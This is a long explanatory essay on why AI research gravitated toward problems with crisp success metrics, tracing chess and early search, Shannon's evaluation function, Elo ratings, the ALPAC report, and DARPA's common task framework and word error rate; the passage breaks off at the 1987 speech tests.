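# Why AI research gravitated toward problems with crisp success metrics

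## What makes a success metric crisp?

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have had to decide what counts as success, and for some tasks this is easy. A chess program wins, draws or loses. A program that labels photographs either matches the label on file or doesn't. It is harder to decide whether a program has written a good essay, because two careful readers can disagree and nothing in the essay can show which of them is right. Many of the field's most famous results come from tasks that are easy to score, namely chess, speech transcription, image labelling, Go, predicting the shapes of proteins and, more recently, formal mathematics.

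A crisp success metric is a scoring rule that people agree on in advance and gives the same result no matter who applies it. People who train AI systems more often say "verifiable". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a law that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

A recent proof shows how crisp a verdict can be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it in a day, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently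 written checker accepted the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, and that several more checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof.

A checker can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but a person still has to make sure that the statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the wording in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. So the verdict did depend on human judgement, but the experts had judged the wording of the question, where they could not favour anyone's answer.

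### Benchmark, ground truth, test set, objective function

A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset or environment, and a metric, published so that researchers can compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community has to adopt it as its shared way of comparing methods. The usual textbook example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The program names the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent, or 13 mistakes in 10,000, and that researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

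Ground truth is the answer that the scorer treats as correct. If a handwritten digit is labeled 7, a program that answers 1 loses the point even if the writer meant a 1. A metric is crisp when scorers agree on the score, but the score can still be wrong because the answer key can be wrong. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined popular tests of natural language understanding and found a passage that described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question was whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The answer key listed "true", so every scorer who applies it will make the same mistake.

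A test set is a collection of examples that researchers keep out of training and use only for scoring. If a teacher sets an exam using sums already worked on the blackboard, students can pass from memory, so the teacher needs new sums to find out who can add. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that for a test score to be a fair estimate of how a system will do on new cases, the test examples must be independent of the system, drawn at random from the same source as the new cases, and numerous enough that luck averages out.

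An objective function is the quantity that a program is built to maximise or minimise. For a route planner it might be minutes of travel. The objective and the benchmark's metric need not be the same thing: a digit reader typically learns by reducing a penalty for putting too little probability on the right digit, while MNIST simply counts correct answers. Still, the closer they are, the more directly an engineer can turn a scoring rule into a training method. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quoted, described modern AI programming in just these terms. A person specifies an objective, such as accuracy or a reward, and a search procedure finds a neural network that does well on it. (A reward is the number a learning system receives for what it does, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error toward higher reward.)

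### The properties inside the word

When people call a task crisp or verifiable they usually have several things in mind at once, and these can come apart.

The definition above contains only two of the properties that make a success metric crisp. The rule is fixed in advance, and applying it needs no judgement. Fixing the rule early matters because a team or a sceptic who chooses a measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that supports their side.

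Success metrics depend on human judgement to different degrees. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that this marking practice had been refined over decades, and that the exercise went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was. In another exercise, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful. That result is informative, and it is a score of a sort, but a different panel might have scored the designs higher.

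Three further properties are whether scoring takes little effort, whether it is fast, and whether it can be repeated many times. Wei asks for a check that takes seconds and can run on many solutions at once. Sudoku qualifies because a completed grid is easy to check, even though the puzzle is slow to solve. Wei's counterexample is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test. Fast scoring does not guarantee that it can be repeated. A central bank may learn within hours how markets took its decision, but it cannot go back and try another decision on the same morning, so its problem is not what Karpathy calls "resettable".

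Wei also wants the check to rank solutions, so that a nearly correct answer scores higher than one that is far off. Most benchmarks mark each item only right or wrong, but averaging over many items gives a graded score that shows small improvements.

People can sometimes make a metric crisper by doing the slow part of checking once, in advance. Wei gives the example of a programming exercise. Reading someone's code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough test cases, a computer can quickly check any number of attempts. An answer key does the same for a mathematics contest.

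Sixth, the rule should be hard to satisfy without doing the task. Many otherwise tidy metrics are weak in this respect. Declerck and colleagues note that language systems can pick up accidental patterns shared by training and test questions, and so give the right answer without any real evidence for it. Tests borrowed from human life raise a related worry. The bar exam is useful because a person who passes it can probably do much else that lawyers do. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out, in relation to GPT-4's exam results, that nobody has shown that this link holds for a machine.

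The last feature is a human reference score, which helps readers judge how good a result is, though a metric can be crisp without one. For example, Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, so there is no human score to beat, but a program can check the solutions. When a human reference score is possible, obtaining it can be the most expensive part of the test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

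### Five tasks compared

| Task | Fixed rule, no judgement? | Cheap and fast? | Many times over? | Hard to satisfy without doing the task? | Human reference score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Yes; the rules of the game name the winner | Yes | Yes, millions of games | Yes; winning is the task | Yes, professional players |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Yes; closeness to the shape found in the laboratory | Yes, once a laboratory has done the slow and costly measurement | Yes, for every protein with a measured shape | Yes, if the measured shape stays secret until the predictions are in | No obvious one; the rivals are other methods |
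| Transcribing speech | Nearly; count the wrong words, after settling how to treat spellings and hesitations | Yes, once somebody has typed a reference transcript | Yes | Mostly, though success on clear recordings may not carry over to a noisy room | Yes, human transcribers |
| Showing that a drug works | Yes, if the trial names its endpoint beforehand, such as survival after five years | No; years of work and great expense | Rarely | Yes for survival, less so for a stand-in such as a blood reading | No; the comparison is a placebo or an older drug |
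| Giving good policy advice | No agreed endpoint | No | No; events happen once | No; persuasive advice can pass for good advice | No common score on which to rank the experts |

Go is the only row in the table without a serious reservation. Proteins and speech come close because once someone has paid for the ground truth, everyone can score their results against it.

The last two rows call for different remedies, although both could be described as "hard to measure". The Newsroom America article, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, mentions both difficulties together when it says that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A drug trial has a crisp metric, because two statisticians who follow the same protocol on the same data should get the same answer, but a lack of money, time and patients prevents researchers from running a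 million trials. With policy advice, no amount of money would settle whether a plan that raised both wages and rents was a good one. A researcher could score a part of the advice that has an endpoint, such as a forecast of next year's unemployment rate. But advising also involves deciding which outcomes to want, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

### What a claim of superhuman performance requires

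Superhuman performance is a result better than that of the best humans on the same task under the same scoring. People often use the term more loosely, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* calls it "a vague term". A valid claim needs a task that people and machines both attempt, one score for both, and a fair human comparison, which is where most problems arise.

To begin with, which humans? Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-like ability). In the summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an "expert" system performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms 100 per cent of humans. Researchers have often settled for much less. For years they scored programs that play Atari video games on this scale:

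normalised score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human baseline − random play)

A score above 100 per cent meant better than the human baseline, and people readily called that superhuman. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) applied the same formula to human world records. Their median across the games was about 4,400 per cent, compared with about 200 per cent for Rainbow, a leading program, so the baseline was closer to a beginner than to a champion.

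Scores also depend on the conditions under which they were measured. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks on which the best systems beat the human score in six. Declerck and colleagues found that the systems had answered the full test sets, while the people had mostly answered small samples, in one task only 3 per cent of the questions. On another task the workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which the researchers suggest may help explain the machines' large lead. These differences don't prove that careful, decently paid readers would have beaten the machines, but they make the published gap poor evidence of the machines' superiority over such readers.

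Better reporting makes it easier to judge comparisons between people and machines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important way in which their test differed from the machine's. Canaan and Togelius (2019) studied contests between people and game-playing programs in *Leveling the Playing Field*, and doubt that any such comparison can be completely fair. That seems right, and it is a reason to read the conditions of a contest before its headline result. Still, if the margin is large enough, the result can hold even when the conditions were quite unfair.

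Even the standard examples fit the definition unevenly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names AlphaGo, a Go program, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as systems that are superhuman in single domains. AlphaGo beat a human professional champion, Lee Sedol. AlphaFold was tested against other prediction methods, with laboratory results as the ground truth. It far outperformed those methods, but in its case "superhuman" means something closer to "better than anything people had built".

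Under this definition, tasks like the last one in the table cannot enter the list of superhuman results, whatever machines can do. A program might already give better economic advice than any living economist, but without a common score nobody could show whether its advice is better or worse. This raises the questions of why AI researchers so often chose problems with crisp metrics, and how that choice affected the list of successes people now cite.

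## Why did the first AI researchers choose games and puzzles?

AI researchers preferred problems with a clear test long before anyone published a benchmark. In August 1955, four researchers proposed a summer study of what they called "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed seven aspects of the subject. Under one of them, the size of a calculation, the proposal defined a problem as well defined if somebody can "test mechanically whether or not a proposed answer is a valid answer". It added that a machine can solve such a problem by trying every possible answer in turn.

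The founders' list also included language, abstraction and creativity, and they described no test for any of these, so they intended to study more than the problems they could score. But the testable problems were the only ones for which they could already name a method guaranteed to find an answer if one existed.

Marvin Minsky, one of the four, set narrower limits in his survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He wrote that he would usually assume problems were well defined from the start, meaning that each comes with "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". His examples were proving theorems and playing games with precise scoring rules, and he noted that most of the experimental work he discussed was of this kind. There was still little experimental work. Minsky wrote that a visitor from another planet would find a few machines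 proving undistinguished theorems, a few playing games and occasionally beating their designers, and some telling hand-printed letters apart.

### Why search needs a checker

Early programs relied heavily on a method called generate-and-test, in which the program produces candidate answers one at a time until one passes a test. Someone who has forgotten the code of a padlock with three dials can do the same, pulling the shackle at each of the thousand settings until it opens, without knowing anything about locks. But if the shackle has rusted shut, the right setting feels just like the wrong ones, and trying all thousand achieves nothing. Similarly, a computer could in principle print every possible twenty-word sentence, including some splendid first lines for a novel, but it would have no way to pick them out.

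A way to check solutions is necessary but rarely enough. In an interview for the broadcaster WGBH, Minsky recalled that exhaustive search worked very well on a few problems that were small enough and had "a way to tell when it's solved". Chess and checkers, which researchers took up because people like those games, were far too big. In his survey, Minsky put the number of move choices at about 10^40 for checkers and 10^120 for chess. He added that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long over chess. Researchers therefore looked for heuristics, which are methods that make a search more efficient, even if they occasionally fail.

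A score that ranks failed attempts can help a program search for a solution. If the test only gives a yes or no, a failed attempt rules out just one candidate. Minsky considered a program that also has a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. Such a program can make progress even if nobody has defined a final goal. But he pointed out that a comparator alone is no faster than trying everything. The program also needs some way to estimate which untried candidates resemble the good ones.

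A program that can score its attempts can use hill climbing, which means making many small changes and keeping those that raise the score. Minsky described a machine with many adjustable inputs and one output to maximise. The program changes each input slightly, measures the effect on the output, takes a step in the best direction and repeats. The method's great attraction is that the effort of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The obvious danger is getting stuck on a low peak, where no small change helps but better settings exist elsewhere. Minsky thought that the usual trouble on very hard problems was finding any peak at all, because most small changes have no effect and a few have very large ones.

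### Shannon's case for chess

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories and another of the Dartmouth four, had already argued for working on chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance. He hoped a solution would serve as a "wedge" for harder problems, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls, making simplified military decisions and orchestrating a melody.

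In "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" (1950), Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules sharply define both the allowed moves and the goal. The game is neither trivial nor too difficult. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Finally, people generally believe that good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. The clear goal was only one of his reasons, and the last had more to do with persuading people than with measuring success.

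Chess has a perfectly crisp result, but it comes at the end of the game, and no program can look that far ahead from the opening. Shannon's remedy was an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is for White. In his illustration it has the form

f = sum of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

In the sum, a king counts for 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each legal move counts for 0.1, and each weak pawn for −0.5. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and has five more legal moves, the position is worth 5 − 3 + 0.5 = 2.5 to White.

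The program uses this estimate to choose a move, assuming that each side will play its best. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions. For each of White's moves, it keeps the lowest score, since Black will choose that reply. In Shannon's example the three lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. This procedure is called minimax, and it works the same way at any depth.

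Shannon described his coefficients for pawn weaknesses and mobility as rough estimates. A programmer could change a coefficient they doubted, play more games and see whether the program won more often. Researchers could therefore use the clear results of finished games to improve the uncertain scores they used during play.

### Why chess rather than Go or checkers?

Checkers, Go and the matchstick game Nim also have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a clear goal alone doesn't explain why researchers favored chess. The historian Nathan Ensmenger took up that question, starting from a remark by the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. In the mid-1960s, when Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, he called it the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work.

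Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, took Kronrod's comparison further than he probably intended. Historians of biology have shown that the fruit fly suited the routines of a university laboratory as well as the theory of heredity, and that choosing it favoured work such as tracing inherited traits over work such as studying embryos. Ensmenger found that chess had similar practical advantages. It was far better known in the West than Go and had prestige as an intellectual's game. Many early computer scientists played it, and employers looked for chess players when they hired programmers. Players had been writing down their moves in a standard notation for generations, so researchers had a huge stock of games, openings and puzzles for testing their programs.

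They also inherited a measuring scale. In the 1960s the US Chess Federation adopted a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the system predicts player A's average score against player B from their ratings, Ra and Rb:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Under the Elo rating system, two equally rated chess players each expect to score 0.5 points per game. A 200-point rating lead raises a player's expected score to about 0.76, or 76 points from a hundred games, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. Players gain rating points when they do better than predicted and lose them when they do worse. A computer that enters tournaments can earn a rating the same way, so chess researchers got a human reference score for free, which can be the most expensive part of a modern test.

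Chess ratings let people measure how far programs still had to go to match the best humans, and there was no comparable scale for translation or common sense. In *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article on the Dr. Dobb's website, L. Stephen Coles observed that the ratings of the best programs had risen by about 40 points a year and those of the best humans by about two. He extended both trends and found that they would cross in 1997, at a rating of about 2,820. The year was right, though Coles thought new hardware might make it happen as early as 1994.

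### What the tournaments rewarded

Programmers began holding computer chess tournaments, modeled on human ones, in the mid-1960s. In 1967, a program from MIT became the first to beat a person in official tournament play. Ensmenger argues that these contests changed researchers' goals.

Shannon had distinguished two kinds of chess program. Type A examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while Type B examines only the promising lines, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type B, but he described Type A in detail, and it proved easier to build. One Type A program from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. A programmer could also change the evaluation function without breaking the rest of the program, and the same program played better on a faster computer.

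A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning helped further. In Shannon's example, the first move the program considers for White guarantees +1. If it then finds that Black has a reply worth −7 to the second move it considers, it can skip the other replies to that move without affecting its choice, because White will not play it. Type B pruning is riskier because the program discards moves that look bad, and sometimes one of them was the winning move. In a tournament that mistake loses the game, and a program gets no credit for thinking like a person. After a Type A program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost entirely gave up on Type B.

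Type A search eventually beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996, and on May 11, 1997 it won the rematch by 3½ to 2½. It had 480 custom chips and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. IBM then took the machine apart. Ensmenger notes the irony that Deep Blue had played too few games to earn an Elo rating.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov surprised many experts. Drew McDermott, who taught AI, had told his students a year earlier that such a win was many years away. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) also noted that many people were now hurrying to explain that the win had no bearing on AI. The American AI society, AAAI, held a workshop on the question, and its proceedings, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), include papers called "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

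John McCarthy, the first-named author of the Dartmouth proposal, was among those disappointed. He had complained for years that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) imagined that geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

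McCarthy described ideas he thought tournament programmers had abandoned. One was selecting which moves to examine, as Type B programs did. He said programmers gave this up around 1969, though he later learned that Deep Blue did some of it deep in its search. Another came from an early Soviet program, which could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. The programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. Programmers had also neglected how people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each before considering how they interact. McCarthy suggested that people would play almost as well on a board 8 squares by 32, but that existing programs would be unable to search deeply.

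Even this critic wanted programs to keep competing, but under different rules. He argued that if tournaments allowed only one second a move on the same model of personal computer, programmers would have to find better ideas instead of faster chips.

### Was chess a good test bed?

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, made the case for chess. In 1973 he wrote that chess was like the fruit fly, and he regarded it as a standard task on which researchers could test many hypotheses and build on each other's findings. Because they aimed to simulate human thought, he and Newell had specified in 1958 that the program must find good moves for the right reasons, a condition that Deep Blue did not meet.

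In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) explained why researchers might benefit from a shared task. He had been asked to comment on a set of excellent psychology papers, but he could not see how they would ever fit together. Psychologists investigated one small effect after another, and old questions became less clear instead of being answered. He proposed that they take one complex task, perhaps chess, and explain all of it, so that each study had to fit with the others. He answered the objection that chess leaves out much of mental life by saying that "no task is universal".

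Research on chess did produce knowledge about people. Coles describes experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A former world champion made no mistakes, and weaker players made more the lower their rating. Everyone did badly when the pieces were placed at random, which suggests that masters recognise familiar patterns and do not simply have better memories. Newell cautioned that related work by Simon and William Chase did not yet explain why masters play better. He said that somebody would have to write a program that used such patterns and see how it played.

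Computer chess also corrected some beliefs about problem solving. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy recalled that the first programmers had expected the evaluation function to matter most. Experiments showed that programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play. In the same review, he predicted that master-level chess would require programs to recognise patterns and divide positions into parts. Deep Blue showed that he was wrong, and settling the question required a game with an undisputed winner.

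Ensmenger and McCarthy show convincingly that tournaments led chess programmers to drop particular ideas, but whether chess held back AI as a whole is less clear. Simon told Coles that his early forecast of a computer champion had failed because fewer AI researchers took up the game than he had expected. McCarthy listed several researchers who ignored the tournaments and went on using chess to study intelligence. Nobody can say what the tournament programmers would have discovered if they had worked on something else.

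### Toy problems, and no way to compare them

Chess was the most ambitious of the many small, tidy problems that early AI researchers studied, which also included logic puzzles and stacking children's blocks. Critics came to call these toy problems. They worried that in removing the messy details, researchers had also removed the difficult part of intelligence.

Minsky's laboratory built a robot to stack blocks, using a camera and a mechanical hand. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that everyday problems like this turned out to be much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults find hard. The robot needed programs to see, to plan and to check that each step had worked. It also had to avoid taking blocks from the tower it was building. A chess program doesn't need to see the board or check that a move has worked, because the notation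 gives the exact position of every piece. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that AI researchers' attachment to games was a mistake, and that they should build machines that deal with the physical world.

The British mathematician James Lighthill made a broader attack in 1973, in a report for the council that funded British university science. In his review of the report, McCarthy argued that Lighthill had misunderstood the field, but he partly agreed that AI had deserved the criticism. He wrote that much of the work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something no computer had done before and published the fact, often without a coherent account of how the program worked. Even the computer chess community published the scores of its tournament games as though nobody could inspect the programs to find out why one had missed the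 right move.

Newell was more optimistic in the same year. He thought AI, unlike psychology, had "the ingredients of accumulation", because new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors had done and more. The two men were describing different things. A researcher could see that a new language program beat an older one at the same job, but each laboratory chose its own job, and no common measure existed for deciding whether a theorem prover, a block stacker or a language program represented the better approach to intelligence. McCarthy thought the field was confused about what its achievements were, and that this was one reason nobody had written a comprehensive review of it.

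Chess players had a rating system to measure skill, but it did not transfer to other areas of AI. In 1994 Coles wrote that speech and language, robotics and common-sense reasoning still lacked a "crisp linear scale" like the chess ratings, and that defining one was part of the challenge. By then, American funders had begun to impose one on speech research, at least, through shared data, a fixed metric and a neutral scorer.

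## Why did funders start to demand a score?

American funders began to demand scores after two disappointments, first with machine translation and then with speech recognition. From the mid-1950s, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation, chiefly of Russian scientific papers. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. Its chairman was John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

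### Translation without a yardstick

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation". Agencies paid from $9 to $66 per thousand words, and expensive translations were not always good. So one committee member, the psychologist John Carroll, set up an experiment in rating translations.

The committee also had results from a test in which people read the same Russian documents in either a human or a machine translation. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When an editor had corrected the output first, the figures were 3, 11 and 13 per cent. But correcting it took so much work that when Georgetown University tried this in 1962, the result cost more than an ordinary translation and took slightly longer.

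These results were worse than those of a famous demonstration in January 1954, when Georgetown and IBM showed a program that produced clean sentences such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." The committee printed some of those sentences next to four recent systems' translations of an article about space biology. Two of the translations listed "onion/bow" among the plants that had flown in space, because the Russian word has both meanings and the program left the reader to choose. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

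In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) considered the committee's comparison of the 1954 program with later systems a major flaw in its method. The 1954 program translated only a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later systems, two of them still experimental, had to translate whatever the article contained. He is right that the comparison gives little evidence of whether the programs had improved. But it does show why funders had been too hopeful, since the people who gave the 1954 demonstration had also picked the sentences.

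The committee's first recommendation was research on practical ways to evaluate translations. It also wanted the government to keep supporting the study of language by computer, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. But readers mostly remembered its verdict that useful machine translation was not in prospect. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee's work in *Science*, found that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, says that US funding then "went to zero for more than 20 years". That is slightly overstated, because Hutchins lists projects that lasted until 1972 at Wayne State University and 1975 at the University of Texas. Hutchins also lists others that had ended before the committee reported.

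### "An experience, not an experiment"

Pierce was much ruder about speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a 1969 letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

Pierce also argued on scientific grounds that people hear much less of what others say than they suppose, and guess the rest from what they know. Furui (古井, 2015) recounts one of Pierce's examples, a conversation on a noisy train that native speakers of English can follow but a foreigner fluent in the language can't. Pierce concluded that a machine could not transcribe general speech without intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's.

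He also complained about method. The typical researcher, he wrote, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, so nobody gained any "simple, clear, sure knowledge". The work had been "an experience, not an experiment". This criticism could be true even if speech recognition was possible. If a laboratory reports that its program worked fairly well on its own recordings, another laboratory can't tell whether the method was good or the speaker was unusually clear.

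Bell Labs stopped its own research on speech recognition. Furui says the lab resumed it several years later, with the help of a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

### DARPA's first attempt

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research for the US military, took the opposite course and began a large speech programme in the early 1970s. Its planners set numerical goals for a system to meet within five years. It should accept connected speech from many speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, and misunderstand less than 10 per cent of what they said. The planners also limited computing to about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

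The best systems came from Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, Hearsay-II, interpreted about 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Liberman reports that people nevertheless saw the programme as a failure, and that DARPA stopped funding it.

Goals of this kind specify the size of the vocabulary, which doesn't show how hard the task is. In a system for booking flights, the word after "from" is probably the name of a city, so the program can ignore the rest of its vocabulary. Engineers measure this with perplexity, roughly the average number of words the program has to choose between at each point. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) gives figures for a later task with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Its perplexity was 1,000 if the program treated every word as equally likely, but only about 60 with a restrictive grammar. Two laboratories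 could therefore both report 90 per cent on 1,000 words even if one had a much harder task than the other.

Liberman describes 1975 to 1986 as a period with no US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation. He means public funding, since companies such as IBM ran their own speech research.

### How DARPA judged its researchers

Elsewhere in AI, DARPA kept funding research generously, with little idea of what it was getting. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing programmes, believed in funding people rather than projects. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), the agency gave a few leading laboratories millions of dollars a year, and the heads of those laboratories helped to plan what it would fund next.

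The managers of these programmes often lacked the knowledge to assess the work. They could not learn much from the researchers' questions to each other, because the researchers kept a "code of silence" in front of their funders. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". They assumed that researchers who spoke confidently and held the room were probably doing well and that those who rambled probably weren't.

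*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes the same period from the researchers' side. Each new proposal had to promise more than the last, so at the end of a grant the researchers declared its problems solved and moved on to something harder. Church and Hestness call this a pyramid system. In the 1980s Church wrote a program to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. People told him that this problem and the rest of syntax were already solved, and that he should work on something harder. When he presented the program in 1988, he was nervous about offering something so modest, but his colleagues were pleased to see a program that worked.

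Funders had few ways to check researchers' claims. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric. Some researchers wanted more rigorous evaluation, including McCarthy, who asked for it in his 1984 presidential address to AAAI.

### Who thought of the competition?

By the mid-1980s, many research managers doubted that speech recognition would ever repay the money spent on it, though many people thought the government needed it. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, with a solution. Church and Hestness also say that Wayne restarted funding by emphasising evaluation, and that no other sort of programme could have got money in America at the time.

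Koch and Peterson, who interviewed DARPA managers and scientists, give a different account, in which another programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed in 1985 that researchers compete for the highest score on data they had not seen. Sears had only a small budget, and a competition would show at once what DARPA was getting for it. Wayne then saw the proposal's potential and organised the first competition in 1987.

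Both accounts may be partly right, and the documents don't settle the matter. David Pallett worked on the tests at the National Bureau of Standards. His paper for the first one, *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987), cites a DARPA planning draft of December 6, 1985 that had already identified the main issues, but the draft is anonymous. Pallett himself has some claim to the idea, because he argued in a 1985 article, which Liberman quotes, that tests on recordings nobody else could use gave little objective information. Researchers working on document search had shared their test tasks since the 1960s. DARPA's managers made a shared test a condition of funding, whoever first suggested it.

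### The common task framework

The arrangement became known as the common task framework. Each of its rules prevented one way a laboratory could mislead its funder or itself.

Before the project started, the organisers worked with the researchers to define the task and plan its evaluation. They published the definition and the plan in advance so that nobody could decide afterwards what the system had been meant to do. They also published the metric as a scoring program, which the National Bureau of Standards (renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988) wrote and maintained. The bureau had no system of its own in the competition, so it had no reason to favour any laboratory.

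All the competitors received the same training data and a second set of examples for checking their progress, so a team could not do better simply by collecting clearer recordings. NIST kept a separate test set back for the official rounds.

The last rule required participants to explain their methods to DARPA and to each other when the results came out. Without it, a funder would learn which system was best, but the other teams would not learn why. Liberman presents the rules as a direct answer to Pierce. The test protected DARPA against glamour and deceit, and the required explanations produced the simple, clear, sure knowledge that Pierce had found lacking.

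### Counting the wrong words

The usual metric for speech recognition is word error rate. The scorer compares the program's transcript with a correct one and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and words that nobody said (insertions).

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The first DARPA tests used questions and commands that a naval officer might put to a database. One was the six-word question "Are there fourteen ships at sea". Suppose a program transcribes it as "there forty ships at the sea". The transcript has one deletion ("are"), one substitution ("forty" for "fourteen") and one insertion ("the"), so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50 per cent.

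The formula's inclusion of insertions matters because the percentage of words correct ignores them. The program got four of the six words right, so its makers could also describe it as 67 per cent correct. By that measure, a program that printed several guesses for every word might get nearly every word right and still be useless. Because the error rate counts insertions, it can go above 100 per cent.

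Before anyone could count words, they had to agree on what a word was. Under Pallett's rules for 1987, "Hong Kong" counted as one word but "Bering Strait" as two. The year 1987 counted as three words, "nineteen eighty seven". These decisions were arbitrary, but two laboratories that made them differently would get different scores for the same transcript.

Everyone involved knew that word error rate is a crude measure. It counts mistaking "fourteen" ships for "forty" as one error, the same as adding an extra "the", though an admiral would care only about the first. The organisers accepted this because the count was quick and left nothing to argue about.

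### The tests of 1987 and 1988

DARPA's first test, in March 1987, had two competitors. A Carnegie Mellon team led by Raj Reddy entered a rule-based system, and BBN, a research company, entered one based on a statistical method called a hidden Markov model.

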